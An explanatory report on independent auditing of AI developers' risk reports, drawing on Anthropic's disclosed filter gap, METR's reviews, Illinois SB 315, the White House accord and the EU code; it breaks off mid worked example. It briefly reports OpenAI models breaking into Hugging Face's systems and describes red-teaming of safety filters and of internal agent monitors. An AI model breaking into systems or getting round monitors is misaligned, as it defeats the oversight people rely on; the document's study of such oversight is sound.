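# Independent Auditors for AI Risk Reports: Skills, Accreditation and Lessons from Other Industries

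## What is an independent audit of an AI risk report?

An independent audit of an AI risk report is a check by people outside the company on what an AI developer has written about the dangers of its own models. The report describes the harm a model could do, or could help someone do, along with the evidence on that harm and the safeguards against it. The auditor compares these statements with the underlying evidence, much of it confidential, and gives a conclusion to readers who cannot see that evidence. Financial auditors have long done the same for company accounts, but the practice is new for AI. When Anthropic (2025), the company behind the Claude models, had the nonprofit METR review a trial risk report, Anthropic described the exercise as a pilot of "a potential future accountability process".

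### A claim that outsiders could not check

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) contains the kind of claim that needs an auditor. The company wrote that "classifier guards", AI filters that read users' messages and Claude's answers, block information in real time that someone would need to make a chemical or biological weapon. It then listed exceptions. A large life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions, a government version ran without the filters for people with security clearances, and a few hundred other users had exemptions. Anthropic rated its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known types of these weapons as "very low but not negligible".

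Anyone with an account can test part of this by asking Claude forbidden questions. Anthropic also pays approved hackers up to $45,000 for a new method that reliably gets past the filters. These tests show how well a filter works where it is running, but not whether it is running everywhere it should be. For that, readers had only Anthropic's list of exceptions, from which the company had removed some details for public safety reasons.

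The list was incomplete. In August Anthropic disclosed that from May 2025 until April 2026 the filters had not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with its models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people had this access and produced about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so the system neither recorded flagged messages nor sent them for review at the time. Anthropic later used one of its models to search the transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Nearly all of these came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attack exercises, and staff who read the remaining 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised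 real-world risk, but it has corrected its February rating from very low to low and now considers other undiscovered gaps of this sort more likely.

The reassurance has the same weakness as the original claim, because an Anthropic model did the searching and Anthropic staff did the reading. Nobody can know whether an outside auditor would have caught the gap in February. Anthropic had not thought of the contractor platforms as a source of risk, and an auditor who only read the report would have missed them too. An auditor who asked for a list of every route into the models, and then for proof that the filter ran on each, would have had a fair chance of catching the gap.

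### The documents that developers write

Risk reports are one of several kinds of safety document, and the contents overlap enough to cause confusion.

| Document | What the developer describes in it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Its rules for itself: which dangers it tracks and what it will do as they grow | The public |
| System card | One model's abilities and behaviour in tests, at release | The public |
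| Transparency report under SB 53, a California law | One new model, with a summary of catastrophic-risk assessments if the developer is large | The public |
| Model report under the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | One model's gravest risks and the reasons for accepting them | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Company risk report | The developer's models and safeguards taken together | The public, usually with cuts |

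Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023. A rewrite in February 2026 added regular risk reports, which the company expects to issue every three to six months, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). In each report, Anthropic explains how each danger could cause harm, what its models can do, which safeguards it has and how much risk it thinks remains. The February report covered four dangers: sabotage by AI models, automated research that makes technical progress too fast to be safe, known chemical and biological weapons, and new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic aims to estimate both how much it adds to the risk from other developers and how much risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices.

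Unlike a system card for a new product, a risk report covers models that never reach customers. In August, Anthropic used its report to disclose an unreleased model somewhat more capable than its best public one. Anthropic says it did not design the risk report to meet every regulatory requirement and that it addresses SB 53's definitions of catastrophic risk elsewhere, so an auditor's approval of the report would not cover the company's legal filings.

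Occasionally the outside body writes the report itself. METR, a nonprofit, did this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assesses the danger from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies took part.

### Evaluation, audit, certification and accreditation

The weapons filter shows how these four terms differ. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, or how well a safeguard holds. The hackers who try to trick the filter are doing an evaluation. An audit systematically checks claims or practices against stated criteria and ends in a reported conclusion. An auditor might adopt the criterion that every conversation passes through the filter unless the user has an approved exemption, and then inspect settings, traffic records and exemption files. Anthropic could fail this audit because the filter was off for 50,000 people,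 even if the filter passed its evaluation perfectly. Certification is a statement by an outside body that a company, product or person meets a standard, such as one for filters against weapons misuse. Accreditation is formal recognition that an auditing or certifying body is competent and impartial.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the fullest proposal for such audits so far, uses these words differently. It calls any measurement of a model or of the organisation around it an "evaluation", and reserves "verification" for confirming a specific claim. It also grades audits by how much confidence they give, using four "AI Assurance Levels".

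METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report shows that an auditor can add more than agreement or disagreement with a conclusion. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research and agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but did not think the report's evidence supported that rating. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey about model use and, in summarising the results, had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its own agreement on its tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone.

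METR calls this a review, which seems more accurate than "audit" because an audit in the strict sense needs stated criteria, and few exist. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators working inside an AI company should see or how they should report it.

Checks also differ in who makes them. In a first-party check, the company examines itself. Anthropic's internal stress-testing team did this for the 2025 pilot, and for the August 2026 report the company also asked a Claude model to look for omissions. It published the model's criticism that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". In a second-party check, a customer examines its supplier, as when a bank inspects Anthropic's controls before buying Claude. Anthropic could have made a second-party check by inspecting the vendors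 that supplied its contractors. It later found that many of those vendors could not have screened out even an attacker of modest means. In a third-party check, the auditor is part of neither the developer nor any of its customers.

### The company, the auditor and the people who rely on the result

The company wants people to believe it without having to show them everything. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would help malicious users and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Being believed also has financial benefits. Brundage and colleagues expect audited developers to win over hesitant customers and to have better evidence if a case comes to court. The Chinese technology site IT之家 noted in *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) that Anthropic was under pressure to reassure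 investors before a planned share sale at a valuation of more than $2 trillion.

An auditor wants enough access to support a conclusion and the freedom to publish it even if the company dislikes it, but neither is guaranteed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR using only the August report, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto the review or cut any part of it, though it made no cuts and the reviewers changed no conclusions. Anthropic announced better terms for the auditor in October 2026. METR staff now get access close to an employee's, and according to IT之家, the company has given up its veto but can still request certain cuts.

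Readers also want different things. An insurer needs figures to set a premium. A firm building a product on Claude would rather not have to test the model itself. Legislators often want to know what a company has left out. After Anthropic found three security incidents involving its models among 141,006 test runs, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked whether those were the only ones. Even expert readers can have trouble evaluating a risk report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi worked through the 186-page August edition and found several of its arguments about misaligned models hard to evaluate as an outsider. Most of these readers are not party to the agreement between the company and the auditor, so they have little say over what the auditor examines.

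### Three kinds of experience

Technical expertise is knowledge of how to train, test, attack and secure AI models. An auditor of the weapons filter needs it to judge whether the hackers' attacks were realistic. Audit experience is practice in setting criteria, gathering and weighing evidence, and reporting a conclusion that withstands challenge. It teaches people to ask for the complete list of traffic routes before sampling from it, and to notice when someone has counted a blank survey answer as a "no". Implementation experience is practice in setting up and running safety or security controls inside an organisation. Someone with that background will suspect that exceptions pile up in internal tools, and that a setting that silences an alarm may also stop the recording.

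Few people have all three, largely because they belong to different careers. Auditors mostly learn by auditing accounts, factories or information systems, and AI researchers rarely have to defend a formal audit opinion. Only a handful of companies run safeguards on the most capable models, so people with inside knowledge of those safeguards have usually worked for a company that now needs auditing. Independence rules exclude some of them. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, and Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period before anyone moves between developer and auditor in either direction. Some sections of a risk report also need another specialist. For biological risks, *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), industry guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, recommends a biologist as well as people who understand AI systems.

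### Why not rely on publication or on government?

Publishing risk reports is useful. Anthropic disclosed the contractor gap in a public report, and thezvi, at first sceptical of these reports, came to support them because of how much the company revealed. But a developer has sound reasons to keep some evidence secret, and that may be the evidence that matters. Brundage and colleagues add that much of the evidence needs expert interpretation, and that a company racing to release a model has a motive to judge its own precautions sufficient. They describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early. An auditor who works with several developers can also compare them and pass on good practice, which is difficult for someone reading each company's report separately.

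Government inspectors could do much of this too. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments alone have the expertise, staff and speed, but they credit British and American government institutes with finding problems that developers then fixed before release. Those tests depended on the developers' cooperation. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the British institute. This is evidence against voluntary testing more than against government testing, because private auditors also need a company's permission, even now that companies have pledged in a White House accord to work with them.

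Anthropic has compared its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison overstates the evaluators' independence, because a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot dismiss its examiners. IT之家 reported that critics of the scheme see possible conflicts of interest, point to the audit industry's own troubles and want stronger government regulation. Brundage and colleagues also do not treat auditing as a substitute for regulation. They think auditing needs meaningful standards and strong incentives to comply with them.

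Outside checking also takes time. Anthropic's August report covered events up to 15 July, and METR published its review on 20 October, about fourteen weeks later. Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brundage and colleagues propose attaching validity conditions to each conclusion, so that it lapses when the company changes something the auditor assumed.

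Developers mostly welcome outside assessment as an addition to their own work. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are leading AI companies, argues that it can complement internal safety processes but cannot replace them, since internal teams know their systems in depth. Anthropic likewise says that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility" whoever evaluates them. The Forum's guidance describes three uses for outside assessors. They can confirm the developer's work by repeating its tests or examining its reasoning, test a safety claim with their own methods, or provide specialist skills and extra staff, which is more a help to the developer than a check on it.

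The Forum's companies and the advocates of full audits disagree about who should decide what to examine. Under the Forum's guidance, which expressly leaves broader auditing aside, developers choose when to bring in assessors and how deep they go. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures, follow problems as they emerge and examine the organisation as a whole. The difference matters a great deal for the weapons filter, because assessors whom Anthropic had asked to repeat its filter tests might well have confirmed every result without being asked to examine the contractor platforms.

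## Which outside audits have AI developers been told, or agreed, to undergo?

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of AI developers' safety work, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the audit as a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York. The requirement does not take effect until 2028. Six companies have promised President Trump that they will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, but they face no penalty if they fail to. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice agree to outside tests of their models, with two exceptions. None of these arrangements is mainly intended to check risk reports.

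### Illinois: an audit against the company's own rules

SB 315 had support from both parties. The state Senate passed it by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits only of "large" frontier developers, which are companies that train a frontier model and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Because of the revenue threshold, a small laboratory with an extremely capable model is exempt until its sales grow enough or a rich company buys it. Developers are unlikely to avoid the requirement by being based outside Illinois. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts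 Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's briefing, the Illinois, California and New York laws together amount to a national standard, because developers of these models operate in all three states and across the country.

Each year a large developer must hire a third party to audit its compliance with Section 10 of the Illinois act. Much of that section requires the company to publish, implement and comply with a safety framework, which the act calls a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the company handles ten matters, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could become dangerous, the safeguards it applies, the security of unreleased models, and the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. The act sets no thresholds or minimum safeguards itself, so the company writes most of the rules it will be audited against.

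If Anthropic promised in its framework to run its weapons filter on all traffic apart from listed exemptions, leaving 50,000 contractors unfiltered would be a material deviation that the auditor would have to report. If it promised only "appropriate safeguards", the auditor might not have to report the same gap. A company that expects an audit therefore has a reason to write a vaguer framework, although vague promises also do less to reassure its customers.

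Risk reports come into the audit indirectly. Section 10 forbids a developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, or about how it manages that risk. Read literally, the requirement to audit compliance with the whole section means the auditor has to consider whether such statements are true, even when they appear in a risk report that no Illinois rule required. The ban has an exception for statements that the company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, and this exception might well cover Anthropic's incomplete list of exemptions. The wording also allows a narrower reading, and auditors and companies could settle on it. The auditor would then confirm only that the right documents exist and that staff followed the procedures in them.

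The Illinois General Assembly also defined catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or committing a cyberattack or one of several listed crimes without meaningful human oversight. Anthropic's section on automated research, where METR thought the evidence was too thin to support the rating, would be audited only to the extent that faster research could lead to such an incident.

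### What the Illinois auditor sees and what everyone else sees

METR's reviewers worked from Anthropic's August report alone, but an Illinois auditor should see far more. The company must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the act. It may impose security rules, such as allowing documents to be read only on its premises and limiting note-taking, copying and removal. Those limits could make it harder to document the audit. The act also requires the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and financial auditors normally keep a file that lets another auditor trace how they reached their opinion. An auditor who could not copy a traffic log may struggle a year later to defend a conclusion based on it.

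The auditor's report must state whether the company has "substantially complied", a phrase that the Illinois General Assembly left undefined. It must describe any material deviations, the reasons for them and possible improvements. It must also contain a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including how the company has appointed and empowered the senior people responsible for them. The report discloses who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest, the methods they used and the kind of information they saw. The lead auditor signs to certify the results.

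Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. It sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The company does the redacting itself and may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of material it removed and explain why, as far as it safely can.

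Even officials who ask for the report have a right only to a redacted version. The act exempts unredacted copies that officials hold from freedom of information requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain one sometimes. If they don't, the auditor would be the only outsider to have seen the whole report. The company must keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

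A company that fails to have an audit done faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The same limits apply to misleading statements, unreported safety incidents and breaches of the company's own framework. Only the attorney general can bring a case. For the smallest company that must be audited, $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, and for the largest developers it is a far smaller share. A bad audit report could do a developer more harm than the fine, because part of the report is public and the attorney general could bring a case over any breach of the framework it describes. The act sets no penalty for auditors who do careless work.

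The duty to hire an auditor begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The act sets no deadline for the first report. The duty to have a framework begins on the same day, so an auditor who started promptly would have no past year of compliance with it to examine. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026), the delay gives the field roughly a year and a half to build the expertise and infrastructure the audits will need.

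### Who may be an Illinois auditor

The Illinois act requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. A firm therefore needs both audit and technical experience, but contractors can supply the technical part. An accounting firm that had once hired AI safety researchers as subcontractors could argue that it qualifies. METR, which has plenty of technical expertise, could also argue that it qualifies, but it would have to show that it can follow auditing standards. The act does not require anyone on the audit team to have implemented or run a safeguard.

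The act does not assign anyone to judge auditors' competence in advance. It requires no licence, registration or exam, and no minimum qualification for the lead auditor who signs. In practice, the company judges competence when it hires an auditor, and a court might do so afterwards if the attorney general argued that no proper audit had taken place. Two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, propose to address this gap by designating or registering auditing bodies. The act's reference to generally accepted auditing standards offers limited guidance, because accountants have a settled body of standards with that name but AI safety has nothing comparable yet. Two auditors who borrow from different fields could therefore reach different verdicts on the same company.

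The act sets two firm rules on independence. The company and the auditor may have no financial interest in each other, and whether and how much the auditor is paid may not depend on the audit's results. Shares would clearly be a financial interest, but a large consulting contract between the two might or might not be, since the act doesn't define the term. The company chooses and pays its auditor and may keep the same one indefinitely. It may also hire the auditor's staff the day after they sign off on the audit, because the act has no waiting period of the kind Brundage and colleagues want. Individual auditors must disclose their conflicts of interest but don't have to step aside.

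### The White House accord

The federal promise is weaker but comes sooner. On 29 September 2026 the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI. Trump has told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" as the term for AI in general, so the accord is not about some future machine (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, though either would come under the Illinois act if it trained a model above the computing threshold.

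Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the wording of the accord, which sets out "four layers of controls and audits". Under the accord, each company will run internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as people intend) during training and use. These controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers and keep models from breaking into technical systems. An internal team will make sure the controls work and the company fixes any faults. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" will assess whether the controls are operating as intended. An independent committee of the board will oversee all this and receive reports from everyone involved.

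Large companies check their accounts in much the same way, with financial controls, an internal audit department, an outside auditor and an audit committee of the board. The accord has no equivalent of the laws that make listed companies publish their accounts, or of the regulators who inspect their auditors. According to the article on Webindia123, the signatories expect the four layers to give the public confidence in the technology, but the outside auditor reports to the board committee. The article does not mention publishing anything.

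The accord's wording is arguably better than the Illinois act's for a failure like the missing weapons filter, because a filter switched off for 50,000 contractors is not operating as intended, whatever the company's framework promised. The wording is less suited to estimates of risk. An auditor could find that every control worked as the company intended without asking whether those controls were sufficient or whether a rating of "very low" was justified.

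The phrase "auditor or evaluator" is also loose. A company could hire specialists to attack one filter and say that it had met the commitment, even if no outsider had examined how it runs its controls as a whole. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains of a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and so has a commercial interest in stricter rules about who qualifies. The question is still fair, because the accord describes the outside body only as "independent" and "external".

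The accord at first had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance.

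The order is awkward because the auditor arrives a month before the standards that define what the controls should do. The auditor could usefully comment on the drafts during that month, but would then be checking controls against standards it had helped write. The board committee may also have no outside findings to consider when it first meets.

The auditor's task also changed slightly. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Monitoring a model's safety is an ongoing job, and broader than assessing whether controls work. The White House's wording may just be a loose summary, but companies can now choose between two descriptions of the task.

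Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism in the announcement. Trump praised the companies' "self-policing" and told reporters that it was very hard to have somebody "get into these models" because they are so complex, although the companies had promised that day to let auditors in. Stan points out that the commitments set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could keep its word by signing a contract on December 31 and waiting years for the report.

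The Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post names no auditor for any of the six. Anthropic could perhaps cite METR or Accenture, which it had already engaged as evaluators, and the accord's wording would probably allow this. However, Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will create meaningful oversight.

### Outside evaluators under the EU code

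The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the AI Act, which is binding. Meta declined to sign that summer.

The EU code's chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models. A developer that signs must test its model for each of the large-scale dangers the code calls systemic risks, and must have independent external evaluators do so too. The evaluators need significant expertise in the danger concerned, skill and experience in evaluating models, and sound information security, and they must agree to protect the developer's secrets. They don't need audit experience, whereas an Illinois auditor must follow auditing standards and may hire technical specialists.

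The code lets a developer do without outside evaluators in two cases. One is when, for the particular danger being assessed, the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a model that has already been through the process. The other is when the developer searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and must justify the omission in its report to the Commission's AI Office.

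The second exception makes sense given how few evaluators there are, but it also makes the duty weakest where specialists are scarcest, which may be where an outside opinion would be most useful. Four weeks is not long to find someone who understands both dangerous viruses and language models and is free before the launch.

After release, the developer must also give suitable outside evaluators free access to the model, including versions with fewer safeguards, unless the model again counts as similarly safe or safer. These requirements cover evaluating the model, not auditing the company. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, does require full audits of the largest online platforms.

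### Reporting duties in California and New York, and the state of federal law

Much of the Illinois act comes from two earlier laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but neither requires an independent audit, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes. Advocates had pushed for the laws to include outside audits, according to MultiState.

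SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they approach using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards, and to state in their transparency reports the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. The Illinois legislation contains the same two provisions and adds a duty to hire an auditor.

California also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but discovering one will often take a whistleblower, an investigation or an admission by the company. Anthropic's contractor gap became known because the company admitted it. Under an audit duty, by contrast, a person with access to the unredacted records looks for misleading statements every year.

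No federal law requires outside review of frontier models. At the end of September, Duball reported that Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would bar developers from releasing an advanced model unless they took part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Other federal proposals would instead have the government license private auditors.

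Illinois has already prepared for a federal law. Section 17 of the act lets a developer comply by following federal rules instead, but only if state officials find that those rules require comparable incident reporting and independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. The White House accord would meet neither condition, because it is voluntary and has no system for reporting incidents.

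### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Binding? | What the outsider examines | Who may do it | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, with audits from 2028 | The developer's compliance with Section 10, including its own safety framework | A competent third party with access to technical experts and no financial interest in the developer | A summary and a redacted audit report |
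| White House accord | No | Whether the developer's controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended | Any "independent external auditor or evaluator" | No stated duty to publish |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary to sign, but the AI Act behind it is binding | The model, for each systemic risk, with two exceptions | Independent specialists in the danger and in model evaluation | Summaries where needed; the evaluators' reports go to the AI Office |
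| California SB 53 | Yes | Nothing compulsory; the developer describes any outside assessment | No rule | The developer's framework and transparency reports |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes | Nothing compulsory | No rule | The developer's framework |

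## How does an auditor check an AI risk report?

The Illinois act and the White House accord specify who must be checked and roughly on what, but not how. For that, an auditor can draw on a workflow that Brundage and colleagues adapted from auditing in other industries, and on METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which have been under way since October 2025. In the workflow, the auditor agrees on a scope, sets criteria, gets access and gathers evidence. The company then comments on a draft, and the auditor reaches a conclusion and publishes a version of it. Afterwards, someone has to watch for changes that make the conclusion out of date.

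### Scope

The audit's scope is a written statement of what the auditor will examine, what they will leave out, and why. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports one section at a time. This allows some depth, but readers can more easily mistake a finding about one section for one about the whole company.

Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error" and describe four ways it happens. An auditor may examine the flagship product while a version of the model with fewer safeguards runs elsewhere. The company may change a setting after the audit. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together, for example when a company connects a model that is safe by itself to powerful tools and leaves it to work for hours. Or the company may protect its public product well but secure its model weights poorly. A thief who steals the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained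 model, can run the model without the company's filters.

Anthropic's unfiltered contractor platforms were a gap of the first kind. To avoid such errors, Brundage and colleagues would extend the audit to the company's computing hardware and how it makes decisions. They also want the final report to list every exclusion and the reason for it, including any refusal of access.

### Criteria, which nobody has settled

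Criteria define what counts as enough evidence. They are fairly easy to write for the weapons filter, but harder for a rating such as "very low" risk. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for frontier AI. They suggest drawing on regulations, international standards, industry practice and the company's own promises, and having experts fill the gaps.

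METR has in effect asked whether it agrees with each risk rating and, separately, whether the company's evidence supports that rating. The distinction is useful because, in its review of the February report, METR agreed with the rating but found that the company's evidence didn't support it. Neither question establishes what level of risk counts as "very low", so two competent reviewers could agree about every fact and still disagree about the rating.

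The way a company writes its report affects how easily an auditor can check it. In the misalignment section of its August report, Anthropic broke its argument into eight numbered claims. One is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that severe and pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely. An auditor can set a criterion for each of these claims and test whether the claim meets it. The seventh claim, that the company's analysis of possible threats is sufficient, is much harder to audit because no test could show that Anthropic had considered every threat.

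Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors write down their questions, measures and standards of success before they see any results, as many scientists now do. Otherwise an auditor who has spent weeks working with a friendly company may be tempted to decide that a borderline result was good enough.

Official guidance covers only part of an auditor's work. In July 2026 NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, issued a best-practice document for outside evaluators. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the document as the network's first and expects it to make evaluations easier to compare. It covers only automated evaluations, so it will not help an auditor interview a safety manager or decide whether a company's approval records are complete.

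### Access and the AEF-1 standard

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) divides an auditor's access into infrastructure, people and documents. Infrastructure includes monitoring systems and unreleased models. Access to people means interviews, demonstrations and sometimes a place in the company's messaging channels. Documents include incident reports and records of what AI agents have done. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors need versions of a model without its safeguards, since these show the worst that could happen if the safeguards failed.

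Companies can protect their secrets by making auditors work on the premises or on monitored company laptops. Auditors also need to protect their test questions, because a model trained on them may pass the test from memory. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to view, keep or train on the questions without the auditor's consent.

A company may still refuse a request. Charnock and colleagues would require it to give the auditor a specific reason. Brundage and colleagues go further and say an auditor should draw adverse inferences from an unjustified refusal, as financial auditing standards already allow. This seems right for a risk report. If a company says it monitors all its AI agents but won't show the records, the auditor should trust that claim less.

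The first standard for these arrangements is AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum, a body for outside evaluators, published in 2025. It sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. According to Brundage and colleagues, it deals with three matters:

- **Access:** the evaluator and the company agree on permitted uses of the access, and the evaluator reports any limits on it.
- **Independence:** the evaluator's pay does not depend on the results, and the evaluator chooses the methods, the measures and the definition of success.
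- **Disclosure:** readers learn who did the evaluation, what it covered, what conflicts of interest the evaluator had, including financial dependence on the company, and what restrictions applied to publication.

Much of this depends on disclosure. Readers can discount a review by someone who saw very little, but only if the reviewer says so. METR does this well, opening its reviews with a note on what it saw and what Anthropic could cut. That is perhaps unsurprising, since Beth Barnes of METR helped write AEF-1, as did Miles Brundage. However, an evaluator could meet all of the standard's conditions and still have no agreed way to decide whether a danger is acceptable.

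When the auditor gets access also matters. Outside evaluators have usually tested a nearly finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught incidents like the one in which OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo evaluates AI models and says it has been taking steps to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But the OpenAI models were in internal testing at the time of the break-in, which supports its argument.

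Embedded evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. In the first such assessment, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The investigators also had so much material that they gave a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

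Auditors who work inside an AI company may still have less access than its employees. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but judged that the agreements gave them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

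### Documents, interviews, logs and tests

Each kind of evidence has a weakness. Documents show what the company meant to do, not necessarily what it did. Interviews can show how staff make decisions in practice, and whether the people who wrote the documents had a reason to make them reassuring. Logs record what happened, but only while logging is switched on. An auditor's own tests are the most independent evidence, but they cover only what the auditor has the time and skill to try.

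METR's evaluation of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how these combine in practice. METR (2026) relied mainly on information from the company: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one member of staff. It also drew on what it knew about earlier models. It supplemented this with its own tests, which it ran over 10 business days through the kind of programming interface that customers use. METR was open about this mix, but a reader who saw only that it had "evaluated" the model might assume it had done much more testing of its own.

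More testing would not always settle the matter, because an auditor who wants to confirm that a model can't do something needs tests that the model fails, and such tests are becoming scarce. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 its 38 hardest software tasks, hoping to find the limit of the model's abilities. It could not find that limit, and said it would need to develop more hard tasks to find it from testing alone. METR still judged that the model was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on trends and on information from Anthropic.

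The Frontier Model Forum describes three ways an auditor can also check the company's own tests. Replication means running a test again, ideally one whose result was surprising or close to a danger threshold. It can expose scoring errors, or a model that behaves differently after a small change in wording. In a methodology review, the auditor judges whether the test measures the right thing. For example, a quiz about viruses might measure knowledge of biology rather than the ability to make a weapon. This kind of review won't catch a mistake in how staff ran the test. In a holistic review, the auditor follows the argument from the results to the safety conclusion and looks for weak inferences and unstated assumptions.

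The holistic review probably matters most for a risk report, because the report is more an argument than a set of scores. But it is also the easiest to do badly, because an auditor can follow the whole argument without checking any of its factual claims.

### A worked example: does a monitor cover every session?

Suppose a developer writes in its risk report that a monitor covers every session in which an AI agent works inside the company. The auditor draws 300 sessions at random from last month's list and finds a monitor record for each one.

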